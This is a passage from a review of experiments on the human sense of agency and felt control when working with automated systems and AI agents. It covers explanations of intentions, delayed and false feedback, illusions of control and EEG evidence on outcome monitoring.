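| Fluency of the teamwork | Higher, but not significantly | W = 556, p = 0.056 |
| Quality of the working relationship | No significant difference | |
| Participant's key presses | Fewer | F = 4.15, p = 0.046 |
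| Team score | No significant difference | F = 0.82, p = 0.370 |

The effects on trust and perceived contribution are modest. Pairing each of the 30 people who saw the intentions with each of the 30 who didn't gives 900 pairs. The statistic W counts the pairs in which the person who saw the intentions gave the higher rating, with ties counting half. That was about 66% of pairs for contribution and 64% for trust, where 50% would mean no difference. The p-values match one-sided tests, which test only for an effect in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, to about 0.04 for contribution and 0.06 for trust. One-sided tests are defensible here because the researchers had predicted an increase, but the result for trust is significant at the 0.05 level only with a one-sided test.

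Participants who saw the intentions pressed fewer keys but performed about as many useful actions, such as picking up ingredients and serving soup, and their teams did not score higher. Le Guillou and colleagues interpret the drop in key presses as a sign that participants were adapting to the partner's plans and wasting fewer movements. It could also mean that participants spent some of each game reading the display.

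Participants who did more themselves scored higher in this task, and those who credited the partner with more scored lower. Le Guillou and colleagues suggest that acting individually worked better in these kitchens than trying to coordinate with this partner. Showing the partner's intentions therefore raised trust in it even though it wasn't especially helpful, which is a concern if operators' trust should depend on how well a system performs.

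The experiment didn't measure the sense of agency. Le Guillou and colleagues used the partner's perceived contribution as a stand-in for acceptability, because people willing to delegate to a system presumably accept it. They write that participants who saw the partner's intentions felt they were giving it more control. If the two cooks divide a fixed amount of control between them, those participants should have felt less in control themselves.

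An operator may credit a system with more of the work and still feel more in control. For example, a cook who can see that her automated partner is fetching the onions may feel more in control of the kitchen because she can plan around it. A single rating of participants' own control would have shown whether they felt less in control when they credited the partner with more of the work. Participants also saw all three levels of intention together, so the experiment can't show which level mattered. Le Guillou and colleagues expect distal intentions to become more important as tasks become more complex.

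### A car that explains its goal and its manoeuvre

The 2026 preprint *Aligning Minds and Machines* does measure agency, and it separates the levels. Participants in simulated autonomous driving either controlled the action themselves or had an AI assist them. The experimenters then varied three more things:

- **The explanation.** Participants received a proximal explanation, a distal one, both combined, or none.
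- **Engagement.** This included whether participants declared their own intention.
- **Conflict.** The AI's choice could agree or disagree with what the participant wanted.

The study measured agency with both ratings of control and intentional binding.

Automation reduced ratings of control, and explanations partly restored them, most of all when they combined the proximal and distal levels. Pacherie's account could explain why the combination helped most. A driver who reads only "Moving left" can predict the manoeuvre but can't tell whether it serves her purpose. If she reads only "Taking the fastest route to the airport", she knows the purpose but may still be startled when the car changes lanes. With both, she can compare what the car does with what she expected at each level.

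The explanations had less effect when participants had declared an intention and the outcome didn't match it. For example, if the driver has told the car that she wants the coast road and it takes the motorway, explaining that this saves ten minutes, the explanation makes it clear that the car overrode her choice. According to the goal-based account of Schreiner and colleagues, no explanation would fully make up for an unwanted outcome.

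Declaring an intention may also make the conflict more noticeable. Someone who hasn't thought about the route has little to compare the car's choice with, and may adopt its goal as her own once she reads it. If so, explanations would help most with passive supervisors and least with those who have a firm view of what should happen. Supervisors with a firm view matter more for safety because they are better placed to notice when the car has chosen badly. The preprint also reports that, in highly engaged participants, explanations strengthened "predictive integration", presumably the link between action and outcome that researchers use binding to track. Engagement therefore doesn't simply make explanations less effective.

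Two related works report similar findings. In a conference poster, *Sense of Agency in Human – AI Interaction*, Le Bars, Houdoyer and colleagues (2023) reported that implicit agency in simulated autonomous driving was highest when the car explained both its proximal and distal intentions. The behavioural part of Houdoyer's (2026) doctoral thesis, also called *Aligning Minds and Machines*, varied the same four factors as the preprint, and later experiments recorded brain activity. Houdoyer concludes that explanations can "partly restore" agency.

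The three works should not count as three independent confirmations. Houdoyer is an author of both the poster and the thesis, and the preprint's design matches the thesis so closely that they probably report the same experiments. Valérian Chambon, who co-authored the poster and co-supervised the thesis, also leads a research project, begun in 2022, on restoring agency in people who work with AI. In the project's summary, *Sense of Agency in an Automated Society*, Chambon already expected that explanations based on levels of intention would improve users' sense of agency. An experiment by a group without that expectation would considerably strengthen the evidence.

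It helps that the combined explanation did best on both the preprint's ratings and the poster's implicit measure. However, ratings can reflect a wish to please the experimenter, and a combined explanation gives people the most to think about, which could by itself shorten their time estimates. Researchers could test the second possibility by adding a message that is as long as the combined explanation but doesn't explain anything.

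### Detailed reasons for a business decision

More explanation doesn't always help. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Margondai, Willox and colleagues (2026) gave 557 students, mostly in business, workplace scenarios such as hiring someone, setting a budget or choosing a supplier, each with a recommendation from an AI. For 278 students, six to eight bullet points explained the reasoning behind each recommendation. The other 279 read the same recommendations as brief statements.

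After each scenario, students rated their agreement with seven statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaged across scenarios, perceived autonomy was 3.73 with the detailed reasons and 3.84 without them (d = −0.19). Based on the published means and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for this drop is roughly 0.01 to 0.20 points. So the detailed reasons probably reduced perceived autonomy, but the effect was small and could have been close to zero.

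Margondai and colleagues report that ratings were lower with detailed reasons in all six scenarios they tested, but the difference was significant in only two, risk assessment and product development, so they overstate the effect when they call it robust. When asked at the end of the experiment, both groups rated their autonomy when working with AI almost the same (3.38 and 3.37, p = 0.89). They conclude that explanations affect how people feel about a particular decision without changing their general attitude to AI.

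The paper also argues that the effect depends on personality and that people who are very open to new experiences benefit from detailed reasons. Among students who were very open, the autonomy score was 3.95 with the reasons and 3.89 without them. That difference of 0.06 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.09 based on the published figures. The data are therefore consistent with no effect in this group, and they don't justify the paper's suggestion to design explanations around people's personalities.

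Margondai and colleagues propose that a long list of reasons might lower autonomy by anchoring people to the recommendation, making the decision seem more complicated, and suggesting that the AI has already done the analysis. Someone who reads eight good reasons for hiring a candidate may feel that they only need to approve the choice. The third explanation fits the experiment by Damen and colleagues, in which people felt less agency when they followed a suggestion they could read. A list of reasons makes the machine's part in the decision even more noticeable.

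The driving experiments don't contradict this, because explanations in the simulated car concerned the AI's own actions and so could make its behaviour more predictable. In the business scenarios, explanations concerned a decision the student was supposed to make, so they could replace part of the student's own thinking. Single messages about the next action differ in the same way, depending on whether they announce what the system will do or suggest what the operator should do. If this reading is right, detailed reasons should also lower felt control in a car when the driver has to make the choice herself. No experiment described here has tested that.

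### Autonomy and agency

Margondai and colleagues measured autonomy, which they describe as a sense of volition and ownership over decisions, whereas the sense of agency concerns actions and their effects. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A pilot who turns because an air traffic controller ordered it has little autonomy but may feel fully in control of the turn. A manager may have plenty of autonomy in choosing a supplier but feel little control over whether the goods arrive on time.

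One of the seven statements was directly about control over the final outcome. Another was about responsibility for the consequences, which is related to agency but can also reflect a person's position. The rest were about whether the decision was the student's own, whether it reflected their values, how much their professional judgement mattered, how independent they would feel and how much authority they had. Answers to the seven statements were closely related (α = 0.92), but the paper reports only the combined score, so the reasons may have lowered the rating of control more than the others or not at all.

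The procedure also gave students little opportunity to feel a sense of agency, narrowly defined. They read a situation and the recommendation, then imagined how they would feel and rated statements such as "I would have control over the final outcome". Nothing they did had an effect, so they had nothing to feel in control of at that moment.

Most of the statements would measure agency under a broader definition that also includes the feeling that a decision is one's own. That definition suits people who approve or reject a machine's proposals, since they may do little besides decide. But comparing their ratings directly with a driver's feeling of control over a car would be confusing. The safest reading is that detailed reasons can slightly weaken people's sense that a decision is theirs, and that the effect of such reasons on people's feeling of control over the result is unknown.

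Neither kind of rating shows how much control a person actually has, because self-reports capture only perceived agency, as *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga and Dodge, 2023) points out. Adenuga and Dodge argue that an explanation is one possible first step towards agency because it helps people choose better actions next time. This only works if people can act on the explanation. In one of their examples, a ride-hailing app lets drivers reject passengers. Telling a passenger that several drivers have turned her down explains the long wait but gives her no way to shorten it. Adenuga and Dodge ask why the app should explain the wait at all in this case, although they also think the need for an explanation grows as the wait gets longer. They recommend combining explanations with controls that have a visible effect.

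If the driver of the simulated car reads that it is taking the motorway while she can still choose the coast road, the explanation gives her a chance to use her control. If she can't change the route, a higher rating of her own control would reflect an illusion. Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that explanations may create an illusion of control and that this raises ethical problems, which they weigh against the benefit of keeping operators engaged.

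### What AI agents might explain

AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps on a user's behalf, make it harder to decide what to explain. Asked to handle the communications for a product launch, an agent might study competitors, draft messages to journalists and publish posts, perhaps dividing the work among several sub-agents. The user gives one instruction and may see only the result. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, argue that such systems need less routine conversation with users but more communication about what they are doing. Their paper is a proposal and contains no new experiment. It distinguishes three types of explanation:

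| Type | What it covers | When it would help most | In the product launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-process | How the system understood the goal, its steps and the reasons for them | Before the work starts | The planned steps and which sub-agent will take each |
| Uncertainty | Assumptions, weak sources and likely errors | During or after the work | A warning that the market research relied on few sources |
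| Coordination | How sub-agents divide the work and settle disagreements | Ideally before the work starts | Whether a sub-agent may publish without human approval |

Action-process explanations cover both of Pacherie's higher levels because they include the goal and the steps towards it. Giving them in advance could also avoid the problem that made explanations less effective in the simulated car. If the user reads that the agent plans to aim the launch at investors, but she meant customers, she can correct the goal before the agent acts. Jang and Sundar accept that this may require more conversation at the start.

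Uncertainty explanations extend confidence displays to a chain of steps. A wrong assumption in the market research can affect every later message, so a single confidence score for the finished campaign would not show the user where to look. Coordination explanations have no close counterpart in the driving and cooking experiments, where people dealt with a single artificial partner. Jang and Sundar worry that users will see agreement among sub-agents as confirmation, even when the sub-agents agree only because they share assumptions.

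They also warn that too many explanations can overwhelm people. In their example, ChatGPT's agent mode displayed so many small steps that users might give up checking them. Users also couldn't give the agent instructions while it worked; they could only pause it or take over the browser. As Adenuga and Dodge would predict, a detailed record of the steps is of limited use to someone who can't redirect the agent.

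Jang and Sundar propose letting users choose which explanations they see and when. That would address the finding by Margondai and colleagues, who likewise suggest letting people show or hide the reasons. However, the evidence is indirect. Jang and Sundar cite an experiment in which people felt more in control of a generative AI when they could adjust the tone and length of its answers, which is different from choosing how closely to supervise an agent that acts. Users might also switch off the explanations they most need, for instance because the agent has worked well so far, and still feel more in control because they made the choice.

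## Feedback about the result and about who produced it

Information that arrives after an action cannot make the action easier to choose, but it can still change how much control the operator feels. Suppose a pilot presses a button to turn the aircraft. She might see the turn begin at once or two seconds later, the aircraft might turn further than she expected, or she might read that the autopilot had already started the turn. Her action is the same each time, but the feedback differs in timing, how well it matches her expectation, and what it leads her to believe about the cause.

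The comparator account explains why the timing of a result and its match with what the person predicted should affect the sense of agency. Sato and Yasuda (2005), in *Illusion of sense of self-agency*, found that people felt less strongly that they had produced a tone when they could not predict its timing and pitch. Beliefs about what caused the result are harder to fit into this account, and most of the difficult cases involve them.

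### Late results

Someone who steers a drone's camera by remote control sees the picture move some time after moving the stick. This delay is generally longer than 300 milliseconds, according to *Data Transmission Latency and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2013). When the delay exceeds about that length, operators tend to make a movement and wait to see its effect before making another.

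In the first experiment, nine people used a stylus to move a line on a screen to a target as quickly and accurately as they could. The line followed the stylus with a delay of 0, 250, 750 or 1,500 milliseconds. In another condition, it moved by itself while they watched. A sound signalled success between 250 and 750 milliseconds after the line reached the target. Participants estimated the length of this interval and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly they felt they had controlled the movement.

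As latency increased, ratings fell and interval estimates rose, although latency did not affect the actual length of the interval. At 750 milliseconds and above, the estimates did not differ significantly from those people gave when they only watched. The evidence is weaker than the small p-values suggest, because the published degrees of freedom imply 18 participants when there were nine. Each person completed every combination of conditions twice, so the analysis may have treated the two runs as separate people.

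Berberian and colleagues then tried to restore the sense of agency without shortening the latency. They added a circle called the "Payload Director" to the drone operator's screen. The circle responds to the stick immediately and shows where the camera will end up pointing. Eight people aimed the camera at fixed targets and ten followed moving ones. In both tasks, people felt more in control with the circle, judged the latency to be shorter and performed better.

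The shorter estimates are not good evidence of binding, because participants were judging the latency itself and the circle moved immediately. Better performance may also explain part of the rise in ratings. Whatever the mechanism, the result is still encouraging for designers, because the circle gives operators accurate information about the effect of their own commands.

Knowing about a delay may affect how people judge the system more than how they act. *Operating in the Unknown* compares remote-driving experiments, including one in which the experimenters concealed up to 340 milliseconds of added latency from 18 drivers. It reports that drivers' attitudes seemed to depend on what they knew about the driving conditions, but that unaware drivers adapted their driving as much as aware ones.

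A message about success or failure can affect felt control at least as much as a delay does. In the experiment by Oishi and colleagues, reading "Success" instead of "Fail" had a larger effect (partial η² = 0.69) than a delay of 250 milliseconds instead of 750 (partial η² = 0.44). The message made more difference when the task was harder. People felt more control after a success, and less after a failure, with four obstacles on the screen than with one.

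### A brake that sometimes does nothing

A driver in an automated car might press the brake just as the car starts braking by itself. The car stops smoothly at the line, and nothing about its movement shows her whether the pedal had any effect. Nakashima and Kumada (2020) created a simple version of this situation in *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*.

On each trial, 27 participants pressed a key once to stop a circle as it crossed the screen. They knew that the circle would sometimes stop whatever they did. In each block of 60 trials, the circle stopped regardless of the key press on 45, and the key applied the brake after 100 milliseconds on the other 15. In some blocks, a square marked where the circle should stop. The circle either halted abruptly or slowed down first. After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 100 how strongly they felt they had stopped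 it themselves.

Ratings of control were higher when the key worked, but both the square and the gradual stop reduced the difference. In the block with both, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.067), because ratings had risen for circles the system stopped and fallen for circles people stopped themselves.

Nakashima and Kumada conclude that a visible goal and a gradual outcome could help maintain the sense of agency during automation. But ratings would also converge if participants just found it harder to tell who had braked. The trials on which people pressed the key too late support this second reading. With the square visible, the average ratings on automatic trials were:

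| Type of stop | Key pressed before the automatic brake | Key pressed after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 49.1 | 54.5 |
| Sudden | 55.3 | 23.9 |

When the circle slowed gradually, people claimed about as much control over braking that began before they pressed the key as over braking that began afterwards. They often pressed late, on about 22 of the 45 automatic trials in that block. After a sudden stop, most people noticed that they were late, but individuals' average control ratings still ranged from 1 to 87.5.

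Participants felt more control when the circle stopped on the square, so they took some credit for the system's success. The square also led them to wait longer before pressing the key, which brought the press closer to the stop and could by itself have made the two seem more strongly linked.

### A flash that acknowledges the key press

In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) later tested whether a task-irrelevant response from the circle could increase how much control participants felt. Each of the three experiments had 24 new participants. In the first two, the system stopped the circle on 90 of the 105 trials in each block, always gradually and near a visible goal. Participants again knew that some trials were automatic.

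On half of the automatic trials, the circle briefly turned white when the participant pressed the key. The flash had no connection with the braking. For comparison, one block of the first experiment had flashes at random moments, and one block of the second had a white square that appeared above the circle at the key press. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how far they had stopped the circle themselves:

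| Event on automatic trials | Rating without the event | Rating with it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle flashes at key press, first experiment | 5.82 | 6.08 | 0.007 |
| Circle flashes at random | 5.91 | 5.54 | 0.017 |
| Circle flashes at key press, second experiment | 5.07 | 5.51 | 0.005 |
| Square appears at key press | 4.97 | 5.16 | 0.185 |

When the key did work, the average ratings in the two blocks with flashes at the key press were 6.80 and 6.47. The flash therefore restored between a quarter and a third of the feeling of control that people lost to automation. Random flashes lowered the ratings, so attention alone does not explain the effect. The flash also did not affect when people pressed the key or where the circle stopped.

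In the third experiment, the key always worked and participants knew it. The brake came after 100, 300 or 500 milliseconds, and ratings fell from about 6.4 at the shortest delay to 4.1 at the longest. The flash made no difference at any delay. Nakashima and Kumada suggest that when people know a system may be in control, they ask themselves whether it caused the stop, and that a circle that reacts to their key seems less like something the system controls.

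Careful reasoning is an unlikely explanation. In the first two experiments, the circle flashed only on automatic trials, so a flash proved that the key had not stopped it. Participants who worked this out should have reported less control after a flash.

Nakashima and Kumada also report that the flash helped most among people who lost the most felt control to automation (r = 0.43, 48 people). This could be partly an artefact. If $M$, $N$ and $F$ are a person's average ratings on manual trials, automatic trials without a flash and automatic trials with one, then

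$$\text{loss} = M - N, \qquad \text{gain} = F - N$$

If $N$ is low by chance, both the loss and the gain look large, so the two would be somewhat correlated even if the flash helped everyone equally.

The method also applies only to operators who still perform some actions. A supervisor who only watches presses no keys for a display to acknowledge, and the experiments did not test operators who act only occasionally.

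### Knowing about the help

In a steering experiment by Wen and colleagues, participants felt more in control when the computer secretly helped them. According to Oishi and colleagues, Inoue and colleagues found in 2017 that this effect remains when the help is disclosed, using a message before each trial to tell participants whether the computer would assist.

But a participant who reads that the computer will help doesn't learn which of her key presses it ignored, so she can't work out how the dot would have moved without it. Participants in the braking experiments had the same problem, because they knew that some trials were automatic but not which ones. Marking every discarded command as it happened might reduce participants' sense of control much more, but none of these experiments tried it.

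The amount of help also affects binding when people know they are being helped. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Coyle and colleagues in which participants knew that the computer was helping them move a mouse pointer. Binding persisted with mild assistance but not with stronger assistance.

People may recognise help more readily when they have to choose it. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments, with 2,440 people, on how outside assistance makes people overconfident in their own abilities. Participants judged their abilities more accurately when the help came after a delay or required an active choice. The experiments measured judgements of ability, not of control, but an assistant that waits for a request might also help operators separate their own contribution from the machine's.

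Knowing who is in control also doesn't always preserve a justified sense of agency. In *Illusory agency attribution to others performing actions similar to one's own*, people moved a cursor with a mouse while watching someone else make similar movements. They could attribute agency to the other person despite knowing they were in control.

### Being told who caused the result

When two agents act together and it isn't clear who did what, people rely on other cues. *Action and perception in social contexts* describes an experiment by Wegner and Wheatley in which two people moved one mouse. Participants reported a strong sense of agency over stops the other person had made if they had heard the name of the object under the pointer beforehand.

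A system can remove this ambiguity with a message about who caused the result. In *Sense of agency in joint action*, Obhi and Hall (2011) tested the effect of such information when it is sometimes false. A participant and a second person, who was secretly working with the experimenters, sat side by side with a curtain between them. Both acted when they chose, and the participant's action produced a tone 200 milliseconds later on every trial. A colour then indicated whose action had supposedly caused the tone. Participants said who they thought had caused it, and the experimenters measured binding with a rotating clock.

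The colour changed people's explicit judgements, but binding occurred whichever person the colour indicated. In another version of the task, where the partner was a computer, participants showed no binding, even when they judged that their own action had caused the tone. Obhi and Hall suggest that two people form a shared "we" that acts, whereas working with a computer inhibits the processes behind the automatic feeling of agency. If so, correctly telling an operator that she caused a result would change her belief about it but not her automatic feeling of agency.

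Sahaï, Pacherie and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way*, describe experiments by Desantis and colleagues whose results conflict with Obhi and Hall's. Participants who wrongly believed that someone else had triggered a tone showed less binding and less sensory attenuation, the tendency to perceive the effects of one's own actions as weaker. The results may differ because Obhi and Hall's colour appeared only after the movement, too late to change what people expected while they acted. A belief held before acting could have changed those expectations.

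The absence of binding with a computer has not held up as a general rule either. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, had 46 students use motorised arms to push virtual buttons alone, with a computer or with another student. In the shared conditions, both partners moved the same cursor and felt each other's pull. A tone followed after 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds. Participants estimated the delay on every trial, and at the end they rated their agency in each condition from −3 to +3. The average estimates, from the 41 people in the timing analysis, hardly varied:

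| Condition | Agency rating | Average estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2.57 | 495 ms |
| With a computer | −2.24 | 488 ms |
| With another person | 0.24 | 518 ms |

The differences between these estimates were not significant (p = 0.30), although people felt very little agency with the computer. This is understandable, because the computer picked a button at random and pulled the participant's hand towards it, whereas Obhi and Hall's participants decided for themselves when to act. Woolford and Suzuki also had no condition without an action, so their result shows only that the estimates were similar in all three conditions, not that binding occurred with the computer.

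Binding did vary with reported agency when two people worked together. Compared with their own estimates when acting alone, students who felt they had pressed the shared button intentionally gave shorter estimates than students who did not (d = 0.82). This relationship did not appear when the partner was a computer. In the experiment with Bobby, the artificial partner that could stop a growing circle, binding was slightly stronger than when people worked alone. The effect of a computer partner on binding therefore seems to depend on the task, so Obhi and Hall's result is weak evidence that operators lack an automatic feeling of agency whenever they work with a machine.

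### False feedback about one's own response

Feedback can also mislead operators about what they themselves did. In Kumar, Manjaly and Miyapuram (2014), *Feedback about action performed can alter the sense of self-agency*, 15 students first learned over 300 trials that one key produced a low tone and another a high tone. The instructions mentioned that a participant in the next room could also produce the tones. The main task had 200 trials, which ran like this:

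1. A row of letters appeared, and the participant pressed the key for the middle one.
2. A green tick or a red cross indicated whether the response was correct. On 40% of trials this feedback was false.
3. After another 200 milliseconds, a tone sounded that either matched the key or did not.
4. The participant answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe" to the statement that they had produced the tone.

Kumar and colleagues scored these answers as 1, 0 and 0.5 and analysed only trials with correct responses. False feedback in the analysis therefore always meant a red cross after the right key. They then repeated the experiment with another group, of whom they analysed 13:

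| Tone and feedback | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Matching tone, true feedback | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Matching tone, false feedback | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Other tone, true feedback | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Other tone, false feedback | 0.68 | 0.70 |

When a red cross falsely marked a response as wrong, the usual pattern reversed. People mostly said that they had caused the other key's tone and not the one their own key normally produced. The second group responded correctly on about 95% of trials but afterwards estimated that they had been right on only 66%, so they had largely believed the feedback.

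Kumar and colleagues propose that the red cross changed which tone people expected, so that someone who believed she had pressed the wrong key expected that key's tone and felt agency when she heard it. They argue that people didn't infer their agency after hearing the tone, because they would then have claimed the matching tone whatever the feedback. This argument isn't convincing, because a participant could reason that if she had pressed the wrong key, the matching tone must have come from the person next door. That reasoning would produce the same answers without changing how the action felt, and the experiment included no measure other than self-report that could distinguish the two explanations.

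Under either explanation, if a display wrongly indicates that a pilot entered the wrong heading, she may disown the turn she caused and accept responsibility for one she didn't.

### Feeling in control without being in control

In the braking experiments, feedback made participants feel some control over stops the system had made. Pagliari and colleagues say that similar illusions are common when people work with automated systems.

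Nakashima and Kumada argue that such an illusion could reduce the out-of-the-loop problem, because operators who feel in control should also feel involved in the task. However, the braking experiments tested only whether feedback made participants feel more in control. Participants never had to detect a failure or take over from the system, so the benefit meant to justify the illusion remains an assumption in this work.

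Nakashima and Kumada also raise the main objections. An operator who overestimates her control may behave carelessly and cause an accident. For instance, a driver who thinks her late braking has been stopping the car has little reason to brake earlier. The illusion also confuses responsibility, because someone who felt in control may blame herself for a decision the machine made. And a designer who adds feedback to make operators feel control they don't have may be deceiving them.

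Telling operators about the automation does not fully answer the objection that the display deceives them. Participants in the braking experiments knew that the system often stopped the circle, and participants in the study by Inoue and colleagues knew when the computer was assisting, but both groups still felt in control. An operator might agree in advance to work with such a display and still misjudge her influence when it matters.

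It may be more useful to judge feedback by whether it helps operators distinguish their own effects from the system's. The flash made this distinction slightly less clear. In the first experiment, ratings on trials where the key worked were 0.98 points higher than on automatic trials without a flash, but only 0.72 points higher than on automatic trials with one. The drone operators' circle does better by this measure, because it made them feel more in control by showing them sooner what their commands would actually do.

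Designers may not need an illusion at all where they can leave operators the small but real contribution that Ueda and colleagues recommend.

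## How felt control changes attention to signals and results

An operator's sense of agency may also affect what she does with the system's signals. A pilot who feels that she is flying the aircraft has a reason to check whether it turned as she intended. If she feels that the autopilot is flying, she may look at the same display less often, or give little weight to a wrong heading when she sees it. This may be one way a weaker sense of agency contributes to the out-of-the-loop problem.

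Experiments support parts of this argument. People find objects slightly faster if they control them, and their brains often respond more strongly to the results of actions they chose. But most of the experiments varied how much control or choice people actually had, so it is often unclear whether the feeling of control caused these effects.

### Finding the object one controls

In 2018, Wen and Haggard tested whether people attend more to objects they control. Participants used a mouse to move four circles on a screen. One circle followed the mouse between 0% and 100% of the time, depending on the trial. The other three followed it half the time and otherwise moved randomly. Gaps then appeared in the circles, and participants had to find the only circle with a single gap. The more control they had over that circle, the faster they found it.

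However, the circle with the single gap was always the one linked to the mouse, so participants had reason to look for the circle they controlled. They also had to report how much control they felt, which gave them another reason to identify it.

Later experiments removed these incentives. Students moved the circles with arrow keys and had full control over one of them in the conditions below. The circles stopped before the search began:

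| Version of the task | Search time, controlled circle was the target | Search time, another circle was the target |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled circle was the target on half of the trials | 1,122 ms | 1,459 ms |
| Controlled circle was the target on a quarter of the trials | 1,252 ms | 1,299 ms |
| Target chosen at random, with a colour word as a hint | 1,233 ms | 1,284 ms |

In this version, the controlled circle was the target a quarter of the time, which is chance with four circles, so looking for it no longer helped. Nobody told the students that they controlled a circle, and an arrow showed them which key to press. The advantage shrank from 337 to 47 milliseconds but remained significant (p = 0.020), so most of the larger advantage probably came from strategy. *Self-Motion Holds a Special Status in Visual Processing* had earlier used a search task in which the item people controlled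 was also no more likely than any other to be the target.

In the version with the hint, the word named the target's colour on about 81% of trials. Students were 332 milliseconds faster with a correct hint than with a wrong one, a difference more than six times the effect of control. Control helped by about the same amount whether the hint was right or wrong. If this carries over to cockpits, telling a pilot where to look should direct her attention far more than giving her control of the displayed object.

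The evidence that feeling in control affects attention is weaker than the evidence that actual control does. When the controlled circle was the target half of the time, students who were better at reporting which circle they controlled did not show a significantly larger advantage (r = 0.18, p = 0.41). In the version with the arrows, nobody asked the students about control, and their attention may have gone to whatever had just moved in the direction of the key they pressed.

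*Measurement of the Perception of Control during Continuous Movement using Electroencephalography* compared brain activity on trials where people controlled a movement with trials where they did not, including only trials where they correctly judged whether they had control. When people were in control, a positive wave appeared in the brain's electrical activity about 550 milliseconds after the movement began (F(1,12) = 13.14, p = 0.003). This was roughly when the sense of control developed, and the paper attributes the wave to attention triggered by control.

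Losing control can also attract attention. Wen and Haggard's follow-up experiments suggested that people prioritized a circle when they lost control over it. This would help an operator whose controls suddenly stopped working, but a gradual loss might not have the same effect. According to *Categorical Perception of Control*, people divide degrees of control into categories, and differences within a category, such as between 80% and 100% control, attract less early attention than differences between categories. A pilot might therefore notice a complete loss of control at once but overlook that the aircraft has stopped responding to one command in five.

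### What brain responses to results can show

An operator can look straight at a result without checking whether it is the one she wanted. To study this checking, called outcome monitoring, researchers often use electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They average the recordings from many trials, aligned to the moment the result appears, so that activity unrelated to the result mostly cancels out. They then look for these responses:

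| Response | When or where it appears | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Negative wave about 100 ms after a sound | Early sensory processing |
| Feedback-related negativity | Negative wave about 200 to 300 ms after a result, larger for bad results | A first evaluation of the result as good or bad |
| P3, also called P300 | Positive wave from about 300 ms | Attention to the result, its unexpectedness and its importance to the person |
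| Midfrontal theta | Rhythm of about 4 to 8 cycles per second over the front of the head | Detection of errors, conflict or novelty, and a need for more careful control |

Researchers usually interpret a weaker response to feedback as a sign that the person is monitoring outcomes less, but the response can also be weaker because the person expected the result or didn't care about it. *Effects of subjective and objective task difficulties for feedback-related brain potentials* points out that the P3 is larger after unexpected results, whether they are good or bad, and also varies with motivation. A comparison between conditions is therefore evidence about monitoring only if the results are equally predictable and important in both.

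### When someone else could have acted

Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond self-serving bias*, used EEG to study people who acted alone or in the presence of another agent who could have acted instead. With the other agent present, participants felt less agency, and their feedback-related negativity, an EEG response to outcomes, was smaller. They had the same control over the results of their actions in both situations, so they seem to have monitored the results less because the other agent was present.

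In *Losing Control in Social Situations*, Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2018) then repeated the task with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. Participants pressed a button to stop a balloon before it burst. They lost 1 to 30 points if they stopped it, with smaller losses for larger balloons, and 80 to 99 if it burst. On half of the trials, another player, secretly controlled by a program, could also stop the balloon. If that player stopped it, the participant lost nothing.

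The researchers analysed 20 people and only the trials on which they had acted. A red frame immediately showed who had stopped the balloon, so participants could not be confused about the cause. They still rated their control about half a point lower on an eight-point scale when the other player was present (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.95), regardless of how many points they lost.

Brain activity when the result appeared only partly supports the earlier finding. Visual areas were more active when participants had played alone, which suggests that they paid more attention to the result. But Beyer and colleagues had also predicted a stronger response in prefrontal regions and didn't find one. Regions associated with thinking about other people's minds were more active when the other player was present. Participants may have been thinking about the other player at that moment, which would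 take attention away from the result without reducing their sense of agency.

Some other experiments fit the EEG result. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* cites studies in which the feedback-related negativity was weaker when people acted with others or when researchers changed how much control people had over the results. In *Effects of subjective and objective task difficulties*, the P3 after losses was larger when people acted alone than when they acted with others.

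### Acting under orders

Obeying an order leaves a person with much less choice. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, let participants earn extra money by giving another participant a painful electric shock. They pressed one key to give the shock and another to withhold it, and a tone followed 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later. In one condition they chose freely. In the other, the experimenter stood beside them and told them which key to press. The second of their two experiments included EEG:

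| Measure | Free choice | Under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility, as rated afterwards | 87% | 35% |
| Average estimate of the interval before the tone | 366 ms | 425 ms |
| N1 after the tone | −10.7 µV | −8.2 µV |

The N1 is a negative wave, so −10.7 microvolts is the stronger response (p = 0.012). The tones were identical and equally predictable in both conditions, and whether the participant gave a shock on that trial made no significant difference. Caspar and colleagues conclude that people who obey orders process the results of their actions less, as if someone else had moved their hand.

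The N1 was significantly stronger in a control condition without voluntary movement (−10.0 microvolts) than under orders, so making the action feel passive cannot fully explain how orders weakened the response. Participants may also have been distracted, because the experimenter watched them closely while giving orders but looked elsewhere when they chose freely.

The N1 result is better evidence about coercion by a person than about carrying out a machine's choice, because an order to hurt someone is very different from an autopilot's instruction to turn right.

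### Free choices without an audience

*Control and Consequence*, a doctoral thesis (Giersiepen, 2025), comes closer to the situation of someone who carries out a system's decision. In its first EEG study, midfrontal theta increased more after feedback when people had a choice. This happened after both good and bad feedback, so people were not just taking more interest in their successes.

The second study confirmed the increase. Giersiepen argues that people pay more attention to the results of free choices because they value deciding for themselves, rather than because those results help them make better choices later. The early response again did not depend on whether the result was good or bad, but later stages of processing did.

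Kaiser, Buciuman and colleagues (2021) propose a tentative model in *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation*. In this model, a stronger sense of agency makes people more sensitive to positive and negative feedback, which helps them adjust what they do.

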